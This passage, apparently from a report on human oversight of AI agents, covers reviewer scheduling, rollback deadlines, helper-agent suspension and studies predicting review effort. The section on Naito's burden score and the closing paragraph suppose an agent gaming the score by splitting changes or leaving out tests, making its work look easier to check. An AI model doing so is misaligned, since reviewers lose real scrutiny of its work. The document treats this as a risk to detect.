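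If the agent asks at each step, billing is off for an average of 60 minutes: ten for the swap and checks, 40 in the queue and ten for the review. If the request to reopen billing goes to the front of the queue, it waits only for the review in progress to finish, which takes eight minutes on average.

The company could instead reserve the reviewer at 9:30, 11:40 and 12:00, when the agent is expected to need answers. If everything runs on time, billing is off for only 20 minutes. But if copying takes two and a half hours, the agent doesn't ask to switch until 12:10, after both later slots have passed. Both requests then go into the ordinary queue, and the company wastes 20 of the 30 reserved minutes unless the reviewer can fill them with other work.

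It is better to reserve one block of the reviewer's time, starting at the latest likely finish. If copying takes between 90 and 150 minutes, the agent will be ready to switch by 12:10. From 12:10 to 12:40, the reviewer can approve the switch, wait during the swap and checks, and then decide whether to reopen. If copying takes the expected two hours, the finished copy waits for half an hour, but at a safe pause point.

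| Plan | Reviewer time, copying on time | Reviewer time, copying 30 minutes late | Billing off, copying on time | Billing off, copying 30 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at each step | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Ask at each step, with reopening at the front of the queue | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Reserve three slots at the expected times | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
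| Reserve 9:30–9:40 and 12:10–12:40 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

With a single block, the reviewer spends ten extra minutes waiting for the swap and checks, but a late copy wastes nothing and never extends the time that billing is off. This applies ground holding within a task, placing the delay at the last point where waiting does little harm.

### A deadline and a way back

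The agent also needs the equivalent of a fuel reserve, in case the reviewer is called away. Suppose the company can tolerate an hour without billing, going back to the old table takes ten minutes, and the company wants 15 minutes in reserve. The latest time to start going back is then

60 − 10 − 15 = 35 minutes after billing goes off

The swap and checks take ten of those minutes and the review takes another ten, so the reviewer has to begin within 15 minutes of the request. If review times follow an exponential distribution (c² = 1), a request in the ordinary queue would miss that limit about 59% of the time. A request at the front of the queue would still miss it about 18% of the time, and those migrations would be undone because the review started too late. This is a good argument for the reserved block.

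Treating a reviewer's silence as an ordinary refusal would leave billing off. The safe default is to go back to the old table, and the reviewer should approve that default along with the switch. The time limit also has to suit the task. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives examples of a reminder after four hours, escalation to a manager after 24 hours and a timeout after seven days. Those limits may be reasonable for an expense claim, but not for a company that can't take payments.

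Going back to the old table is easy only until billing reopens. After that, new payments exist only in the new table, so going back would lose them unless someone copied them across. Deleting the old table should therefore be a separate task, days later, with its own approval.

For longer tasks, a common design from database research is the saga, which splits the work into small steps and pairs each with an action that reverses it. If a step fails, software reverses the completed steps, starting with the most recent. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to agents by recording each step's inputs and outputs so that the system knows what to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the inputs for the reversing actions, which it can get wrong. *POLAR* (2026) adds that in systems of this kind, people can audit the reversing actions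 only after they have run. Writing these actions before the task starts, and showing them to the reviewer in the approval request, would address both problems.

Some steps can't be undone. A company can refund a charge, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. It also notes that undoing one agent's steps may disrupt the work of other agents using the same data. For example, if a second agent has already sent invoices from the new billing table, restoring the old table leaves customers with invoices that the company has no record of.

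Staging avoids much of the risk of waiting by delaying a change's effect until someone approves it. An agent can save emails as drafts or publish code to a test environment. Releasing code to 1% of users is a weaker form of staging because a fault still reaches those users during the wait, but it gives the reviewer some evidence.

### Stopping helper agents with their parent

Pausing an agent does not necessarily pause the helper agents it has started. If the billing agent has assigned a helper to email customers about the new invoices, the emails may go out while a reviewer is deciding whether to go back to the old table.

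*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a related problem on the servers that run language models. When a user changes an agent's instructions, requests from the old version may still be running. The system first withdraws the old version's permission to publish output, then limits how much longer it can run, and cleans up its memory later. It also keeps completed work that is still valid, so the new version doesn't have to start from nothing.

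An agent should also suspend its helper agents before it asks a question whose answer could change their work, because suspending them later cannot recall an email they have already sent. Stopping five helpers may take a minute, but if they all depend on the parent agent's permission to act, software can withdraw their permission almost immediately. Each tool that sends an email or changes a record would check that permission before it acts. During a pause, helpers could still read files or run tests, but not change anything outside the task. If someone cancels the parent, the helpers should stop completely.

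### Tasks that need a reviewer before they start

If a task will need a person's decision during a stretch where waiting does harm, it should not enter that stretch until a reviewer is free. A task with a safe pause point just before the stretch can start without a reviewer and wait there, as the billing migration does. A task with no such point should not start until a reviewer is available.

Live negotiations are the clearest case. If a supplier's offer stands for ten minutes and the average wait for a reviewer is 40, the agent will often lose the deal or have to decide alone. A reviewer could stay available throughout, but an hour of talks with two five-minute decisions would use 60 minutes of reviewer time for ten minutes of review. Setting limits beforehand, such as a maximum price and a latest delivery date, takes less reviewer time and lets the agent accept any offer within them. If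 an offer falls outside the limits, the agent can decline it or ask for a break. If the company can't accept either outcome, someone has to be present.

If a change to a database table cannot pause but requires no decisions while it runs, the reviewer can approve it beforehand and do other work. Someone who could repair the database should still be available.

A reviewer should cover only one of these stretches at a time, because two agents could need an answer in the same minute. The reserved time must also be subtracted from the group's declared capacity. If a reviewer has 42 minutes an hour for review, a 30-minute block leaves 12, enough for one ten-minute review instead of four. The scheduler should start fewer other tasks for that hour, or the block will make them all late.

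## Review difficulty that is not known in advance

A ten-minute block of reviewer time helps only if the review takes about ten minutes. A declared rate of two reviews an hour similarly assumes that items take about the same time to review. Aircraft counts also ignore differences between flights, but planners can check a sector's figure against years of similar traffic. A review group has no such history with an agent whose underlying model changed last month, and the agent's next piece of work could need a minute of review or a whole day.

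Even ordinary reviews vary widely in length. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) reports observations of ten developers at a software company during 34 reviews of colleagues' code. The reviews took 19 minutes on average and ranged from 1 to 75 minutes. About half took nine minutes or less, while the nine longest took 63% of the total time. This gives a c² of about 0.9, close to the 1 in most of the earlier examples. The developers explained their thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down. Nobody seems to have published similar timings for reviews of agents' work.

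### Two attempts at prediction

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to identify high-effort pull requests as soon as an agent submits them. They used 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They counted a pull request as high-effort if its total number of reviews and comments, including bot messages, was in the top fifth. Their model used only information available at submission, such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types and the length of the description.

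The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | AUC of the full model | AUC using size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Repositories the model had not seen | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Size alone predicts nearly as well as the full model on later pull requests but much worse in unfamiliar repositories, perhaps because projects differ in how much discussion a change of a given size attracts. A company that adopts such a model would be using it on unfamiliar repositories, so 0.83 is the more relevant figure.

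A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful warnings. Among changes of fewer than 51 lines, the AUC was 0.96, but changes that needed heavy review were so rare that they made up only 3.5% of the riskiest fifth. A scheduler that set aside extra time for those 340 changes would have needed it for about 12. Dao and colleagues also looked at changes that needed heavy review but that the model had missed, and found small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback.

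In July 2026, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues tried to predict the number of review comments and the hours until a change merged, in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. Their predictions were off by an average of one comment and 24 hours. Many pull requests get no comments, so an error of one is larger than it sounds. R², the share of the variation between pull requests that a model accounts for, is a better guide. It was 0.20 for comments and 0.12 for time to merge.

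These results are compatible because picking out the top fifth is much easier than predicting an exact number. Suppose that out of 25 pull requests, 20 get no comments, four get 5 each and one gets 130. A model predicts 0 for the first 20 and 30 for each of the other five. It separates the top fifth perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but its R² is only 0.22 because it predicts 30 comments both for the pull requests that get 5 and for the one that gets 130.

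The samples also differ. Both studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests, but Pansuriya and colleagues include changes written by people. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies of AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and thresholds they used.

### Comments and minutes

Even with a perfect forecast of comments, a scheduler would not know how long a review will take. Among the 34 reviews that Heander and colleagues observed, the 21 that produced comments took longer on average, at 27 minutes compared with 6 for the other 13. But one review without comments took 21 minutes, and one with comments took two.

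Most comments on agents' pull requests don't come from people. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of the agent pull requests in their AIDev sample received no review. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Only 18% of the comments were people's remarks about the change, including brief ones such as "thanks". Dao and colleagues report that leaving out bots' messages changed only 1% of their labels, so bots may not distort the ranking much, but a ranking by number of messages still doesn't measure anyone's working time.

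Comments may also understate the work of reviewing agents' code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each takes. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up the ranking by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by 0.8 places. These rankings are self-reported, but they suggest that more of the effort goes into work that leaves no comment.

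In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated than at identical code without the label. The label added 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex 25-line section, but made no meaningful difference for very short pieces. Review time therefore depends partly on what the reviewer believes about the code, which a line count doesn't measure.

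Time to merge is a worse measure of review difficulty than comments, because the change may spend most of that time waiting for a reviewer. A change that an agent submits on Friday evening and a reviewer approves in five minutes on Monday morning takes about 60 hours to merge.

Neither prediction study measures how many errors reviewers caught. A pull request with no comments may be correct, or nobody may have read it. A scheduler trained on such records would set aside little time for the kinds of work reviewers usually approve without much scrutiny, and that work would then get even less scrutiny.

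Pansuriya and colleagues point out that a small change may need a lot of discussion if it raises a question of design or correctness, while a large one can merge quickly if it follows an established pattern. For example, a reviewer might need an hour to think through a single line that alters who can see customers' invoices, but only a few minutes to check a variable renamed across 200 files.

### Disagreement about risk

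Reviewers may also disagree about which work is risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had a language model label the same 125 agent actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three simulated reviewers reached a κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45. Turan designed the roles to differ in their attitude to risk, so the result shows how much that attitude affects their judgments, but it doesn't measure how often real reviewers disagree.

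How much people agree depends on what they are judging. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two industry professionals judged a phone agent's actions as safe, unsafe or failed. They agreed about 85% of the time, with a κ of about 0.75. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with shared guidelines reached 0.82 when they marked harmful steps in agents' work. People who rated a drug-discovery agent for *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reached 0.63 on whether its answers were complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on relevance, clarity and scope. Training and clear guidelines probably help, but these studies can't prove it because they used different tasks.

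Software reviewers also disagree. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative votes. These patches needed one or two more reviewers than others before acceptance, so disagreement uses capacity that a scheduler has not set aside. If each change normally gets one full review and a quarter of changes need a second, the load rises by 25%.

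In 70% of the patches with mixed votes, the positive votes came first. Some of these patches would presumably have passed without objection if only the first reviewer had voted. A quick approval is therefore weak evidence that a change was easy to review.

### Naito's burden score

Naito proposes to estimate the burden of a submission by counting its features, without judging its content. For a patent application, these could be the length of the text, the number of claims and the number of references. The software divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field. If xᵢ is the result for feature i and wᵢ is the weight of that feature, the score is

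S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

A submission at or below the median on every feature scores 1. Naito compares two other submissions. Submission A is twice the median on all three features (2, 2, 2). Submission B is ten times the median on one feature and a fifth of the median on the other two (10, 0.2, 0.2). The table shows their scores under four formulas, with every weight set to 1.

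| Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the features | 6 | 10.4 |
| Multiply the features | 8 | 0.4 |
| Take the largest feature | 2 | 10 |
| Multiply, counting anything below 1 as 1 (Naito's choice) | 8 | 10 |

Simple multiplication makes B look trivial because its two low counts cancel out the high one. Naito's version prevents this but still reflects how burdens can multiply. For example, an examiner who must compare every claim with every reference makes four times as many comparisons when both counts double.

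The scores don't measure time, and nobody has tested whether A takes eight times as long to review as an ordinary submission. They also depend heavily on the weights. If all the weights were 0.5 instead of 1, A would score 2.8 and B 3.2. Naito recommends estimating the weights from recorded review times and switching to the additive formula if it fits better.

The score can also be gamed. For code, the features might be lines, files and services changed. Suppose an agent splits change A into two halves, each changing half the lines and half the files but affecting the same services. Each half then has features (1, 1, 2) and a score of 2, so the total falls from 8 to 4. If reviewers still have to read the two halves together, the split doesn't reduce their work.

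An agent could learn such tricks without anyone intending it. If low-scoring changes reach reviewers sooner, and developers train the agent to get its work approved quickly, training will reward low scores. The agent might make its work harder to check by writing denser code, or by leaving out tests and explanations because they add lines. Naito warns that people using AI may learn to beat the score within a year or two, and advises withdrawing the score when it stops working.

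### Planning with uncertain estimates

Naito's cap on review hours protects reviewers even if every estimate is wrong, but a scheduler can't use it alone to decide how many tasks to start. A launch hold therefore still needs an estimate and a margin for error.

The timings from Heander and colleagues show how large that margin might be. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day for review. At an average of 19 minutes each, 15 reviews would just fit, but if their lengths varied as much as those in the study, they would overrun on about four days in ten. To finish on nine days out of ten, the scheduler could admit only 11. If it knew in advance which reviews would take more than half an hour, it could admit about 13. Sorting reviews into these two classes would therefore recover about two of the four lost reviews, but only if the sorting were perfect. On days when reviews go quickly, the reviewer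 can use the remaining time for short items from the stock of finished work.

In practice, this means weighting items by class. A group might count a routine library update as 5 minutes, an ordinary feature as 20, and anything that affects billing, permissions or data deletion as 45. The class depends on what a change could damage as well as on its size, so the one-line change to invoice access counts as 45 minutes. Written rules matter because reviewers may disagree about what is risky. The weights should also account for items that take longer than expected. If one in ten "5-minute" updates needs 45 minutes, the class should count as 9 minutes, its average.

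Reviewers can correct an estimate early. Heander and colleagues found that a review begins with an orientation phase, when the developer works out what the change is for and how it fits in. A reviewer could spend the first three minutes on this and then confirm the class or move the change to a longer slot. If the same person returns to it later that day, little of that work is lost. Someone has to make sure that long reviews get a slot, because developers in the study sometimes chose what to review based on how much time they had.

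Agents can also deliver work that is easier to check. In the sessions that *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes, reviewers tended to read small changes (up to 176 lines in 6 files) straight through. They split larger changes into parts or organised their reading by difficulty. Smaller deliveries may therefore make review times more predictable, as long as each can stand alone.

How easy a change is to review depends only partly on its size. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Rahman and colleagues distinguish reviewability from correctness, since a correct change can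 still be hard to review if nobody explains it. The survey did not measure whether these features save time, so a company would have to test that.

Better dashboards may not help people check agents' work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, gave 16 developers a tool for planning and following several coding agents at once. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate but did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. The study was small and could have missed a modest improvement in either. If the result holds, such a tool would give reviewers more work to review without making that work easier to judge.

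### A calibration trial

A company could test a measure of review load in about four months. It would spend the first month finding out how long reviews take when nobody is rushed.

1. Keep the queue short, so that reviewers can take as long as they need.
2. Record active minutes for each review, leaving out meetings and breaks, and add any repairs that follow later.
3. Before each review, have software store several estimates without showing them to the reviewer: the number of lines, the class and Naito's score.
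4. Send a random tenth of the changes to two reviewers, who work independently.
5. Test each estimate on a later week and on a team whose reviews played no part in setting the weights.

The double reviews show how accurate an estimate can be. If two people typically need 10 and 25 minutes to review the same change, no estimate based on the change alone can predict both times. The separate team matters because the model that Dao and colleagues tested did much worse in unfamiliar repositories. If lines or classes predict review time nearly as well as a complicated score, the company should use the simpler measure.

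Over the next three months, the company would test whether the measure helps reviewers catch errors. Each morning, software would randomly assign each reviewer a daily limit, either a fixed number of changes or a fixed total of estimated minutes. Both limits would allow the same amount of work on average, but the limit on minutes should prevent a reviewer from getting several long reviews on the same day. The company would plant similar errors under both limits and compare the shares that reviewers catch.

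Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 planted errors under each limit. If one item in 20 contained a planted error, ten reviewers who together handle 1,000 items a week would see enough for both limits in about 12 weeks. This would take up 5% of their reviewing time. Detecting a smaller difference, or getting separate results for each class of work, would require a much longer trial.

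If reviewers catch the same share under both limits, a simple count is enough and the company can drop the weights. If the limit on minutes works better, the company should adopt it but keep comparing each agent's estimated review minutes with the actual minutes. If an agent's reviews start taking longer than estimated, its model may have changed, or it may have learned to produce work that only looks easy to check. Either way, the company needs to raise the agent's weights before the scheduler starts more of its tasks.
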